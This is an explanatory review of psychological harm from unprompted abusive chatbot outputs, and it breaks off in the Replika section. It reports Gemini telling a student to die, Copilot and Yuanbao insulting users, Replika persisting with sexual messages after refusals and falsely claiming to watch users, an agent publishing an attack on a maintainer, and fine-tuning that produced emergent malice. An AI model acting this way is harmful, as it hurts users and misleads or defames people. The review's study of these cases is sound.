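# Psychological harm to users from unprompted abusive AI outputs

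## What is an unprompted abusive output, and what would count as psychological harm from one?

An unprompted abusive output is text or an image from an AI system that insults, threatens or harasses a user, or urges them to harm themselves, when the user neither asked for it nor provoked it. Most of these systems are chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that answer typed messages in ordinary prose. Some are general assistants, while others, called companion chatbots, are designed and sold as a friend, partner or confidant. Such abuse is occasional but can be extreme. In one case, Google's Gemini sent a user a message telling them to die.

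Few researchers have measured how reading an unprompted abusive AI output affects a person. Most of the relevant evidence comes from related subjects, such as the work of content moderators, online harassment and insults from machines. Whether any of it applies here depends on what happened to the user and what counts as harm, so both need to be defined first.

### How a chatbot comes to produce an insult

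A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict how a piece of text continues. The training text includes books, news articles and forum conversations, and to predict a forum quarrel well, the network has to model the people quarrelling. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the result to an author who can voice many characters. A second stage of training adjusts the network so that one character, a helpful "Assistant", supplies the replies. When a user writes a message, the network continues the dialogue with what that character would probably write.

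A chatbot can easily produce fluent insults because its training text is full of them. When a person makes a cutting remark that fits the victim's situation, the fit is evidence of intent, since people seldom compose such remarks by accident. The fit isn't evidence of intent in a chatbot, because the same process of continuing text produces both insults and algebra hints. An AI system could still intend harm, as Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has goals of its own behind the character, but the wording of an insult can't show whether it does.

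OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists some reasons a model may fail to maintain its helpful character: training never covers every situation that users create, and a model can behave well in training for reasons that lead it to behave badly elsewhere.

### Three tests

An output falls under the definition if the user did not request it, did not provoke it, and is its target or unwilling reader.

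Industry rules already include the request test. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, rules out "gratuitous abuse, harassment, or negativity toward individuals" unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise. In one example, a user mentions being a short, balding computer science professor and asks for a roast, and refusing is the wrong response. But a request permits little beyond what it asks for. Hateful content about protected groups remains off limits even on request, and a user who asks for jokes about their hairline has not asked for a message wishing them dead.

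Provocation is harder to judge. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations from 2023, most of them from a site where people compare chatbots. They estimated that 0.90% of user messages mistreated the assistant, counting both insults and attempts to force a model out of its rules. Provocation was therefore rare in these conversations, though abusive outputs may well cluster in the few that contain it. In their audit, only 11.5% of the messages that their word list flagged for profanity contained profanity aimed at the assistant. Anyone reviewing a transcript should count insults or threats against the chatbot as provocation, but not cursing at a wrong answer.

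*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI counsellors, describes roles that help identify the target of an abusive reply. A "perpetrator" abuses the client directly. In the example, a client complains about treatment at work and the reply calls the client useless. The other roles introduce, amplify or tolerate hostility, which in the examples is directed at other people. Those replies are failures too, but the user is not their target. The phrase "unwilling reader" extends the definition to material with no named target, such as a sexual image that the user never wanted. An answer can still be bad and upsetting without being abusive. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) includes a survey participant who asked about the symptoms and causes of genetic diseases and got distressing personal material about patients.

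Four invented exchanges show the tests at work.

A fourteen-year-old pastes in a fractions problem and gets a reply saying that she is too stupid to be worth the electricity. This is about as clear as cases of unprompted abusive output get, because she politely asked for help with arithmetic and the insult is directed at her.

If a man asks an AI to roast his new haircut, the roast is not an unprompted abusive output, even if it hurts more than he expected. But if the reply also tells him that his family would be happier with him dead, that part is one, because it goes beyond anything he asked for.

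If a user spends ten messages calling a chatbot worthless garbage and the chatbot then abuses them back, the definition excludes that reply because the user provoked it, even though the user is clearly the target and didn't ask for abuse. The reply may still hurt the user, and the developer may still want to fix the behavior.

Unprompted sexual messages are harder to identify with companion chatbots because some people use these chatbots for flirtation or erotic role-play. Suppose a woman describes a bad day at work and the chatbot replies with a sexually explicit message. If she has never raised the subject, the message counts as unprompted. If she started an erotic role-play the week before, a reviewer would have to ask how far it went and whether she had ended it. Once she has written that she wants the sexual messages to stop, any later ones count as unprompted, whatever came before.

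### A ladder of outcomes

Passing the tests shows that an output is unprompted and abusive, but not whether it harmed anyone. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that nobody can judge psychological harm from a single AI response, because harm depends on the user and may build up over many exchanges. The behaviours they study, such as a chatbot claiming emotions or asking the user to stay for its sake, plausibly affect users through repetition. A message urging suicide is abusive even if it is sent only once, though its effect still depends on who reads it.

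Psychological harm here means a negative effect on a person's mental state or functioning, from distress lasting hours to a diagnosable disorder. The possible outcomes form a rough ladder:

1. Momentary upset: a jolt of fear, shame or anger that soon fades.
2. Distress that lasts for days.
3. Impaired sleep, work, study or relationships.
4. A diagnosable disorder.
5. Self-harm.

Momentary upset falls just short of psychological harm. Harms are ordered by severity, but a person can experience a more severe one without first experiencing the milder ones. For example, someone can self-harm without a psychiatric diagnosis.

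Each level of harm needs different evidence. For momentary upset, researchers can ask people to rate their mood just before and just after they read the message. Distress over days requires repeated ratings, because people who look back months later may misjudge how long they felt bad. Impairment requires records of daily functioning, such as sleep logs or missed shifts, ideally including some from before the message for comparison. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), which includes a scheme for rating distress in online posts, also uses impairment as a threshold. It rates distress as mild if the writer mentions no effect on daily life, and as at least moderate if sleep, work, study or relationships suffer or if the post expresses hopelessness or any suicidal thinking. For self-harm, the evidence would be medical records or a coroner's findings alongside dated chat logs. These mainly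 establish the order of events rather than the cause, which is a difficulty in the lawsuits over long conversations that preceded suicides.

Chandra and colleagues analysed 290 episodes, reported by 279 people, in which a chatbot had affected someone badly. The self-reports cover much of this range.

| Effect on daily life | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| None noticeable | 5.2% |
| Barely noticeable | 43.4% |
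| Interfered with daily activities | 44.8% |
| Interfered significantly | 6.2% |
| Unable to carry out daily activities | 0.4% (one episode) |

Of the negative effects reported, 34.1% lasted a few days, 27.6% lasted a few weeks, and 3.8% lasted over a year. The researchers recruited only people who already reported a negative effect and had a history of mental health difficulties, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how common such effects are among users in general. Besides abuse, the episodes included wrong answers, refusals and relentless cheerfulness.

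Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) comes up most often in this area, but its diagnostic criteria fit a single abusive message poorly. SAMHSA's *DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for PTSD* (2014) reproduces the criteria from the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which require exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. The person must have lived through the event, witnessed it in person, learned that it happened to someone close, or had repeated or extreme exposure to its details. Exposure to details through electronic media counts only if it is work-related. The person must also have at least one symptom of intrusion, such as unwanted memories, at least one of avoidance, two changes in thinking or mood and two in arousal, all lasting more than a month and causing significant distress or impairment. Epocrates' *DSM-5-TR Diagnostic Criteria for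 Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2024) lists the same exposure requirement in the current revision, and Epocrates' *DSM-5-TR Diagnostic Criteria for Acute Stress Disorder* (2024) lists it for PTSD's short-term counterpart.

A content moderator can qualify for a PTSD diagnosis through exposure at work, but a user who reads an insult at home can't, and one who reads a message urging suicide very probably can't either. A threat that the reader takes for a real danger to life would be an arguable case. Users who don't qualify could still be diagnosed with depression, which requires no qualifying event, or adjustment disorder, which can follow a stressor of any severity.

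### Questionnaires and cut-off scores

To diagnose PTSD for research, clinicians or trained staff interview the person. The standard interview, CAPS-5, rates 20 symptoms. *Long-term PTSD prevalence and associated adverse psychological, functional, and economic outcomes*, a follow-up of adults 12 to 15 years after a suspected serious injury, counted only symptoms with a definite or probable connection to that event. Anyone who says a chatbot's message caused a disorder needs to show the same kind of connection between the symptoms and the message.

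Interviews are slow, so many studies rely on questionnaires. On the PTSD Checklist for DSM-5, or PCL-5, people rate how much each of 20 symptoms has bothered them in the past month from 0 to 4, for a total between 0 and 80. Researchers treat everyone at or above a cut-off as a probable case, but the cut-off they choose varies a good deal. Guidance from the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies (ISTSS), *PTSD Checklist for DSM-5*, suggests 31 to 33. Pettrich et al. (2025), with data on 443 trauma-exposed people in Germany, recommend 34 for clinical use, 38 for estimating how common PTSD is, and 42 or 43 for identifying clear-cut cases.

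In *Validation of the PCL-5 in Dutch trauma-exposed adults*, a cut-off score of 16 identified everyone with PTSD and correctly ruled out 90% of those without it, but only a third of the people it flagged had PTSD. In a group of 100 people, five of whom have the disorder, the cut-off would flag all five plus nine or ten of the other 95, so about two in three flags would be false. That share rises as the disorder gets rarer, and PTSD is presumably rare among people who have read one nasty message.

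Health.mil's *Assessment for PTSD* (2024), guidance from the US military health system, warns against diagnosing from any screening score alone. The percentage of a group that "scored above the cut-off" is a measure of symptoms, which don't amount to PTSD without a qualifying traumatic event.

### Why exposure and distress can go together without cause

A cross-sectional study measures everyone once. Suppose one asks 200 chatbot users whether they have ever received an abusive output and whether they feel distressed. Half of the 200 already have depression and use chatbots for hours a day, so they run into more of everything, abuse included. Now assume that the abuse has no effect whatsoever:

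| Group | Saw abuse | Distressed among those who saw it | Distressed among those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with depression | 40 | 20 of 40 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| 100 without | 10 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| All 200 | 50 | 21 of 50 (42%) | 39 of 150 (26%) |

The example is constructed so that abusive outputs cause no harm. The bottom row appears to show harm because depression raised both exposure and distress. Distress can also increase reported exposure, if distressed people remember hostile messages better or read hostility into neutral ones.

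Real chatbot data can mislead in this way. Zeng and colleagues found that within a conversation, a user's next message is more likely to be hostile when the assistant has apologised. But when models are compared with each other, those that apologise more receive less hostility after their replies (a correlation of −0.47). Either result alone would lead to the wrong conclusion about apologies. They also found that the rate of user hostility varied thirteenfold between models, mostly because different models attracted different users. Much of the difference was already present in users' first messages, before the model had replied.

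A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether distress rose after the message or was already there, though something else, such as a divorce, may have caused the rise. Such studies are scarce because they are expensive. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour, covers only the precursors of harm, since measuring harm itself would mean observing users over time.

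Experiments deal with the third factor by randomly assigning people to receive either an abusive or a neutral message, so that depression and divorces are equally common in both groups on average. Researchers can combine the two designs, as in a longitudinal randomised trial of extended chatbot use that Akpinar and colleagues cite. But an ethics board is unlikely to let researchers send death wishes to randomly chosen participants, so experiments on abuse tend to use mild insults and short follow-ups. These experiments provide evidence about momentary upset but little about more severe harm.

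### How large, and how much exposure

A real effect can be tiny, so researchers also report an effect size. A common one, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. If insulted volunteers average 34 on a distress scale, the others average 30, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Squaring a correlation coefficient gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to 9%.

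A dose-response relation is a pattern in which more exposure goes with more symptoms. It strengthens a causal reading somewhat, but a confounder can produce the same pattern. In the invented example, the most depressed users might spend the most hours chatting. The relation is also hard to apply to one unexpected message, which is at the lowest end of the exposure range. One message would do a little damage if symptoms climb steadily from zero, but none to most people if symptoms appear only past some threshold. Comparing moderators who see fifty disturbing items a day with moderators who see five hundred can't show which of these is true.

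## What happened in the documented cases, and how common are such outputs?

Most public evidence on unprompted abusive outputs consists of screenshots that users posted and statements that companies made afterwards. The best-known cases date from 2023 to 2026. Some fit the definition only loosely, and in a few the user and the company disagree about whether the user provoked the output.

### Bing's chatbot and Copilot

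In February 2023 Microsoft let a limited group of testers use a chatbot inside its Bing search engine, and some soon posted hostile replies they had received from it. Newman, in *Microsoft Responds to Feedback About Creepy AI*, quotes one that accused the user of trying to deceive, confuse and annoy the chatbot, and ended with "I have been a good Bing." Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, asked the chatbot about psychology and its inner desires. According to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of the chatbot's behaviour, it declared its love for him, then claimed that he and his spouse didn't love each other. Roose had invited some kind of confession, but the remarks about his marriage were unprompted. GeekWire reported that the exchange unsettled him so much that he couldn't sleep afterwards.

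Microsoft responded in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing. The company wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that didn't fit its intended tone. Soon afterwards, Microsoft limited all users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day.

A year later, the chatbot, now named Copilot, produced similar outputs. Davalos and Bass (2024), in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*, describe a Reddit user who claimed to have PTSD and asked Copilot to leave out emojis because they caused "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised, used three more, and then said it didn't care whether the user lived or died. Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked it whether he should "end it all". The reply began with encouragement, then suggested he might have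 nothing to live for, and ended with a devil emoji.

Microsoft told Davalos and Bass that people had deliberately written these prompts to get around its safety systems, and that nobody using Copilot as intended would see such replies. Fraser denied having done anything "sneaky or tricky".

The request that Copilot not use emojis spread on Reddit as a way to make it misbehave, so many who tried it were hoping for a nasty reply, and for them the abuse was hardly unprompted. But the request is polite, and someone who really did find emojis distressing could have typed the same words and received the same answer.

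### Gemini, November 2024

The Gemini case is much harder to blame on the user. Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot for homework on the problems of ageing adults. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework* reports that the chatbot answered about 20 prompts normally, until he asked about children raised by their grandparents. The reply addressed Reddy directly ("You and only you"), called him a burden on society and a stain on the universe, and ended "Please die. Please."

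Reddy was sitting next to his sister when he got the message. In CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, he says that it seemed very direct and scared him "for more than a day". His sister recalls a panic she hadn't felt in a long time and an urge to throw all her devices out of the window. Reddy's reaction was more than momentary upset but at the mild end of psychological harm. The public knows little more than this. CBS News interviewed the siblings, but nobody measured their distress, and neither reported lasting effects.

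Some commenters suspected a trick. According to Al-Sibai in *Google's Gemini Chatbot Explodes at User*, they suggested that the user could have built a "Gem", a custom Gemini persona, designed to misbehave, or could have slipped in a message and then hidden it. Reddy told CBS News that he hadn't provoked the reply. He had also shared screenshots and a link to the whole conversation, which makes a crude forgery unlikely but doesn't rule out every trick. Google had good reason to point to manipulation if its records showed any, but it didn't. It said that language models sometimes give "non-sensical" responses, that this was one of them, and that it had acted to prevent similar ones.

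"Non-sensical" is an odd word for a message that was grammatical and clear. The message may also have been partly on topic. Al-Sibai reports that the assignment concerned elder abuse, and people who are being cruel about the old talk of burdens and wasted resources. Perhaps the model produced an abuser's words instead of describing an abuser, but nobody outside Google has been able to test that guess.

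### Yuanbao and Feiya, 2026

The Chinese company Tencent has built its Yuanbao chatbot into WeChat, and tens of millions of people use it every day. In early January 2026, a user called Jianghan posted on the social network RedNote that Yuanbao had insulted him twice within two hours while he was asking it to debug and change code. The Star's *It's HAL out there* quotes the chatbot telling him to "Get lost" and calling one request "dumb". Li (2026), in *Tencent apologizes for rude AI*, translates a longer reply in which the chatbot asked why he was so annoying and accused him of wasting other people's time every day. Jianghan said his prompts contained nothing sensitive or rude, and he posted screenshots and a screen recording.

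Tencent's apology is unusually helpful as evidence because the developer itself checked its logs and confirmed that the user had done nothing to trigger the reply. The company also ruled out a popular theory on Chinese social media that an irritated employee had typed it. It gave little explanation beyond calling the reply "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output".

In the next case, on Chinese New Year's Eve in February, a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a festive image with a greeting wishing the recipient a smooth career. Wallstreetcn's *Yuanbao AI insulted users on New Year's Eve, official apology* (2026) reports that he disliked the results and issued about five commands, none with prohibited words. The early images were poor but harmless. In the last one, an obscenity about the reader's mother replaced the greeting. According to TechNode, Tencent blamed abnormal outputs "during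 multi-turn interactions" (conversations with several requests) and said it had corrected the problem. Neither report describes the man's reaction beyond frustration. People send New Year images to family and friends, so a user who didn't look closely could have forwarded the insult to a relative.

A milder case followed in May. *AI Accounting App Issues Offensive Comments, Causing User Distress* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), concerns Feiya, a Chinese app that comments on its users' spending. When one user recorded buying clothes for their father, the app compared the clothes to funeral clothes. The user was offended, some customers cancelled their memberships, and the company apologised and blamed a flaw in the model. The OECD's software wrote the summary and classed the event as an AI incident because of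 the emotional harm. A filter that looks for threats or swear words would not have caught the remark, because it contains neither.

### An attack on someone who wasn't the user

One widely reported case from February 2026 looks similar but falls outside the definition. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python. He rejected a code change from an AI agent (a program that carries out many steps on its own) calling itself MJ Rathbun, because the project wants a human involved in each contribution and had set that task aside for beginners. The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* summarises the post's argument, which was that Shambaugh felt threatened by competition and wanted to protect his "little fiefdom".

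Shambaugh wasn't using the agent. Its post was also public, so it could damage his reputation. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. Gemini called Reddy a stain on the universe, but nobody would think less of him for that.

The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it before it went up. Shambaugh, the target of the post, estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI or prompted it by hand. Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the case at the time, thought an agent of this type might well do this unaided, but noted that an owner could easily prompt it to do so while staying in full control.

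### What causes it

"Low-probability anomaly" describes how often something happens but doesn't explain its cause. A chatbot builds a reply piece by piece, usually picking each piece partly at random and favouring the likelier ones, so unlikely replies sometimes appear. This randomness alone doesn't explain why a string of insults had any noticeable chance of following a polite request to fix some code.

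Abusive training text partly explains the insults. An industry analyst whom Li mentions went further and guessed that Yuanbao had picked up its language from comments that programmers leave in their code. The guess fits the wording, since a tired programmer might write "Can't you debug it yourself?" to a colleague. But Tencent hasn't published a search of its training data, and nobody has retrained the model without the suspect text to see whether the insults stop. Nearly every large model's training data also contains plenty of abuse, yet nearly all of the models' replies are civil. The training text therefore explains where the words came from much better than why they appeared on that Friday.

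Microsoft believed that Bing's replies drifted over long conversations because the model becomes confused about which question it is answering and tends to pick up the user's tone. It reported no test of either idea. Its limit of five exchanges didn't test them either, because the limit applied to all users at once and Microsoft didn't publish counts of hostile replies before and after.

The other cases only partly fit the drift explanation. Gemini's message came about 20 prompts in, but the obscene New Year image came after roughly five commands, and Copilot could be hostile in its first reply. Long conversations would also be overrepresented among the reported cases even if length had no effect on each reply. If every reply had the same one-in-ten-million chance of being abusive, a conversation with 20 replies would have 20 times the risk of a conversation with one. To show drift, someone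 would have to compare the rate of abuse per reply at different points in conversations, such as the fifth reply and the twenty-fifth.

There is better evidence that chatbots match their users' tone. Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, studied conversations with companion chatbots and found that the more harassing a user's message was, the more harassing the reply tended to be. The finding is a correlation in conversations that users chose to share. It may help explain how a quarrel with a chatbot escalates, but it doesn't explain the abuse of Reddy or Jianghan, who by all accounts were polite.

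*'Take this as a threat'*, in Digital Trends, describes the closest thing to an experiment on any of the press cases. Its reporter, Jacob Roach, spent an afternoon trying variations of the emoji prompt on Copilot, 20 or more times. When Copilot answered without an emoji, the reply didn't turn hostile. When it used one at the end of the first paragraph, the rest of the reply got worse, in one case calling itself the user's enemy and tormentor. Asking it to avoid commas instead caused no trouble. When Roach said only that emojis caused him "great distress", without mentioning PTSD, Copilot still used them but tended to apologise.

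This makes sense for a system that continues text. Once a reply has promised to avoid emojis and then used one, it reads like the words of someone who has just hurt a vulnerable person. That speaker could plausibly be clumsy and apologise, or be cruel and have meant it, and the model sometimes continues as the cruel one. This is an interpretation, and Roach didn't publish how often each version of the prompt went wrong. But he changed one thing at a time and observed the effect, which none of the companies reported doing.

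Researchers have properly tested one other cause, though not in any of these products. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving it a little extra training on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. The examples contained no insults or opinions about people. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. In one prompt, the user just mentioned being bored, and some replies suggested taking dangerous amounts of medicine. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on security. The code was the same, so the effect apparently depended on the kind of assistant the examples portrayed, one that would give insecure code to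 an unsuspecting user.

Narrow training can make a model broadly hostile, but it is unclear whether this happened with Gemini or Yuanbao. A model as badly affected as the one in the experiment would have abused a great many users, whereas Gemini gave Reddy a long run of normal answers first. Narrow training is a slightly more plausible explanation for Yuanbao, because TechNode reported in January that several users had shared similar insults, all from the same narrow task of changing code. However, training on coarse text written by programmers would also produce this pattern. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require access to Tencent's fine-tuning data.

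MJ Rathbun's instructions are easier to check because the agent's owner released the plain text file that set out its personality. According to the file, the agent is a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions, swear where it fits, and not back down if it's right, but should also not be an asshole. Shambaugh found the file strikingly tame, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. He also leaves open the possibility that the agent had rewritten parts of the file itself. A custom persona would have had a similar effect on Gemini, so the theory about a hidden Gem was worth taking seriously, even though no evidence for it has turned up.

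### How often it happens

Nobody has published a good estimate of how often chatbots abuse users who did nothing to invite it. News reports can't provide one, because a rate requires counts of both abusive outputs and all outputs, and the reports contain neither. Many people who get a nasty reply presumably close the window and tell nobody. Those who post it get attention only if it is shocking or funny, and posts disappear. Jianghan's was gone by the Monday after he wrote it, and the story survived because other people had copied the screenshots. Catalogues built on such reports have the same problem. The AI Incident Database, for example, lists the January Yuanbao case as a single incident, although TechNode described several users.

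Even a very low rate can produce many abusive replies. If 30 million people each get ten replies a day from a chatbot, and one reply in 100 million is abusive, that product produces three abusive replies a day, or about 1,100 a year. The Star wrote in January that there had been no earlier reports of Yuanbao insulting anyone, but hundreds of people could have been insulted without reporting it, or none.

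The largest relevant dataset comes from Chu and colleagues, who collected pictures posted between January 2022 and December 2023 in Reddit forums about companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI. They extracted more than 30,000 conversations from these pictures, typically about five messages long. They ran each message through OpenAI's moderation model, which scores several kinds of harmful content from 0 to 1, and counted any score above 0.5 as extremely harmful. About 27% of the conversations contained at least one such message, from either the user or the chatbot.

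Chu and colleagues write that users "overwhelmingly" start the harmful exchanges. Their own counts are much less lopsided. The table shows how often each side's first message above the threshold was the very first one in the picture, and how often it came anywhere in the first four. (The four-message totals are sums of their figures.)

| Type of content | User, first message | Chatbot, first message | User, first four | Chatbot, first four |
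|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 827 | 679 | 1,947 | 2,339 |
| Violence | 662 | 623 | 1,476 | 1,909 |
| Sexual content | 674 | 383 | 1,268 | 1,262 |
| Self-harm | 48 | 14 | 164 | 70 |

Users score higher than chatbots in every category at the first message, but over four messages they score clearly higher only on self-harm, where a high score may well mean that the user was confiding in the chatbot. In one example, a user writes that nobody would miss them and that they will try to end it that night, and the chatbot answers "Goodbye". Chatbots account for 55% of the harassment total, but they also wrote about 55% of all the messages in the collection, so neither side was much more prone to harassment than the other.

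The chatbots did not necessarily start all 2,339 quarrels. If the researchers counted each side's first offence separately, a chatbot's offence recorded at the second message could be a reply to a user's insult in the first. Even in the 679 cases where the chatbot's message comes first, which seem to be stronger evidence, the user may have cropped an earlier provocation out of the picture. Much of the material is also role-play, in which a villain threatens the hero because the user wanted it. The moderation model scores only the words, so its scores don't show whether the user asked for them.

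The collection is also a poor guide to ordinary use, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge, because people post the conversations that stand out. Jokes and mock praise were the most common theme in the comments under harmful outputs, so forum members reward users who get a chatbot to say something outrageous. Complaints from Replika users about unwanted sexual messages are biased the other way, since they come from people upset enough to write.

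More is known about users abusing chatbots than about the reverse. Cawley (2026), in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, reports that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted their chatbots. Zeng and colleagues found that users mistreat the assistant in under 1% of messages. The two findings are compatible because a user with one outburst in hundreds of messages still counts toward that third. Since some users do insult chatbots, a screenshot of a rude reply without the conversation before it is weak evidence that the reply was unprompted.

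Developers are in a better position to measure how often such outputs occur, but the safety results in their system cards for new models tend to cover how often a model goes along with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. A model could do perfectly on both measures and still, very rarely, tell a user who asked for homework help to die.

Testing for events this rare takes very large samples. If each reply has a probability *p* of being abusive, the chance of seeing no abuse in *n* replies is about *e*^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So a tester who finds no abuse in *n* replies can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For 10,000 replies, that limit is about one in 3,300. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100 million would take about 300 million replies with no abuse.

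No one can read that many replies, so software has to screen them first, and it makes mistakes. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it will produce about 30,000 false alarms among those 300 million, along with perhaps three real cases. Swearing alone would cause many of the false alarms. In August 2026 TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* described ChatGPT using the word unprompted about a character in an animated series, which startled the writer but wasn't aimed at him. People would have to read the flagged replies in context, as Tencent did for Jianghan. A company of that size could manage 30,000, and the review would produce an actual rate.

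## What do users report after an AI system harasses or insults them?

The most direct evidence of how chatbot abuse affects people is what users write afterwards, and most of it concerns one app, Replika. Replika is a companion chatbot made by Luka, which markets it as "a companion who cares". It had more than 10 million registered users by October 2024. Since it launched in 2017, some users have complained of unwanted sexual advances from it.

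### From 154,315 reviews to 800 complaints

For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (2025), Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi collected 154,315 English reviews of Replika posted on Google's app store between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped 51,730 that were either under six tokens (words or pieces of words), which gave too little context, or over 68, which would have taken too many resources to process. From the rest, they kept the 35,105 that software rated as negative in mood.

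The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to search these reviews for complaints of sexual harassment, which they defined as unwanted sexual behaviour that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. It flagged 1,040 reviews. Two people read all of them and removed 240 false alarms, leaving 800.

These are real complaints, checked by hand, but they don't give a reliable total. The two readers looked for mistakes only among the 1,040 flagged reviews, not among the roughly 34,000 the model hadn't flagged. The length limit is a bigger problem for studying psychological harm. Describing three bad weeks usually takes more than 68 tokens (about 50 words), so the researchers probably lost many reviews that described lasting effects.

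The 800 complaints make up 2.3% of the negative reviews and 0.5% of all reviews. Neither figure is the share of users Replika harassed, because most users of an app never review it.

### What the chatbot did

Namvarpour and colleagues sorted the complaints by what had happened. A review could fall into more than one group.

| What the reviewer described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
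| Persistent sexual behaviour, often after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted photos, or requests for the user's photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual or romantic talk that led to a sales offer | 93 | 11.6% |
| Safety features that failed to stop it | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

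Many of these cases clearly meet the criteria for an unprompted output. Users told the chatbot "no" and "stop", downvoted its messages, or picked a relationship setting that should have ruled out romance. One user chose "brother" to keep Replika from flirting, but it still flirted.

The sales cases look less like a malfunction. Reviewers described getting a blurred sexual image, followed by an offer of a paid plan, and in the summer of 2024 Luka was still running advertisements that promoted flirting and provocative selfies. The messages still count as unprompted, because the definition doesn't require them to be accidental. But they were sexual, came from a supposed friend, and often continued for days, so users' reactions to them are a poor guide to how people react to one insult from a general assistant while doing homework.

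Harassment complaints never exceeded 3% of a month's reviews, but their timing gives some evidence about their cause. They surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars could first send selfies, and peaked that December, when Luka added erotic selfies from male avatars. The press took up the story only afterwards, so news coverage can't explain the peak. People who complain about every app wouldn't explain it either, if they complain at a constant rate.

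In early 2023, after Italy's data protection agency barred Replika from using Italian users' data, Luka restricted the erotic features, and complaints of harassment fell. This fall is weaker evidence than the earlier rise because some users were angry about losing those features, and many reviews about that would have lowered the share of reviews that mentioned harassment.

### How the reviewers felt

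Most of the emotions in the reviews are discomfort, disgust, anger and disappointment, and "creepy" is a common word. A few people described much worse. One reviewer reported "numerous panic attacks" and nights without sleep after the chatbot said it was going to chase them. Another had downloaded the app to cope with anxiety, wrote that it had "traumatized" them, and said they were crying as they typed. (The researchers reworded the reviews they printed so that nobody could trace the writers, so even the quotations are approximate.)

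If the first account is accurate, the harm included impaired sleep, which is well beyond momentary upset. "Traumatized" is harder to interpret, because in everyday use the word covers far more than PTSD, and no clinician examined the reviewer.

It is also unclear how many of the 800 reviewers were this badly affected. Namvarpour and colleagues counted types of misconduct and complaint, but they had no category for distress or its severity. They mention the panic attacks only as an example, in a passage mainly about privacy and minors. The closest counts are of the 39 reviewers who had wanted a platonic companion and the 24 who said sexual talk had got in the way of support they were looking for.

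Some of the fear was about being watched and had little to do with sex. Replika told users that it could see them through their cameras or that it had recorded them. One reviewer believed that company staff had watched them in an intimate moment because the chatbot had said so. Others concluded that the chatbot was really a team of employees typing. These users feared a human stalker. Their fear may be severe, but it comes from a false belief that a person is watching or typing, and a user who knows that language models make things up might dismiss the same message.

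Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors. One, who claimed to be in elementary school, wrote that it was "gross" when the chatbot flirted and called the two of them a couple. Another said the chatbot kept sexualising them in role-play after they mentioned their age. The researchers noticed that these reviewers expressed disgust more often than fear. This is only mildly reassuring, because the 21 reviews were short and nobody verified the reviewers' ages. A frightened or ashamed child also seems less likely to post a public review than a disgusted one.

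The reviews that Namvarpour and colleagues studied show that some users were upset enough to say so in public, and a few described effects on their sleep and anxiety. The researchers conclude that the toll of harassment by an AI "is not diminished by the non-human nature of the perpetrator". Their data can't support this, because they had no comparable group of people harassed by humans.

### Insults and acted-out suicides in shared chats

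Screenshots show a chatbot's exact words, whereas reviews give the user's account of them. In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gathered 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users had posted as screenshots to Reddit's main Replika forum between March 2017 and March 2023. Each came with the user's post about it, which sometimes included a reaction.

Two researchers read 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts and developed 13 categories of harmful behaviour. They found at least one of these behaviours in 454 excerpts, or 23%. OpenAI's GPT-4o then classified the rest. Across the whole collection, 29% of excerpts counted as harmful, so GPT-4o seems to have applied the categories more freely than the researchers did.

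Zhang and colleagues give each category as a share of the 10,314 harmful instances. Because readers could easily mistake these for shares of all conversations, the last column of the table shows each count as a share of all 35,390 excerpts.

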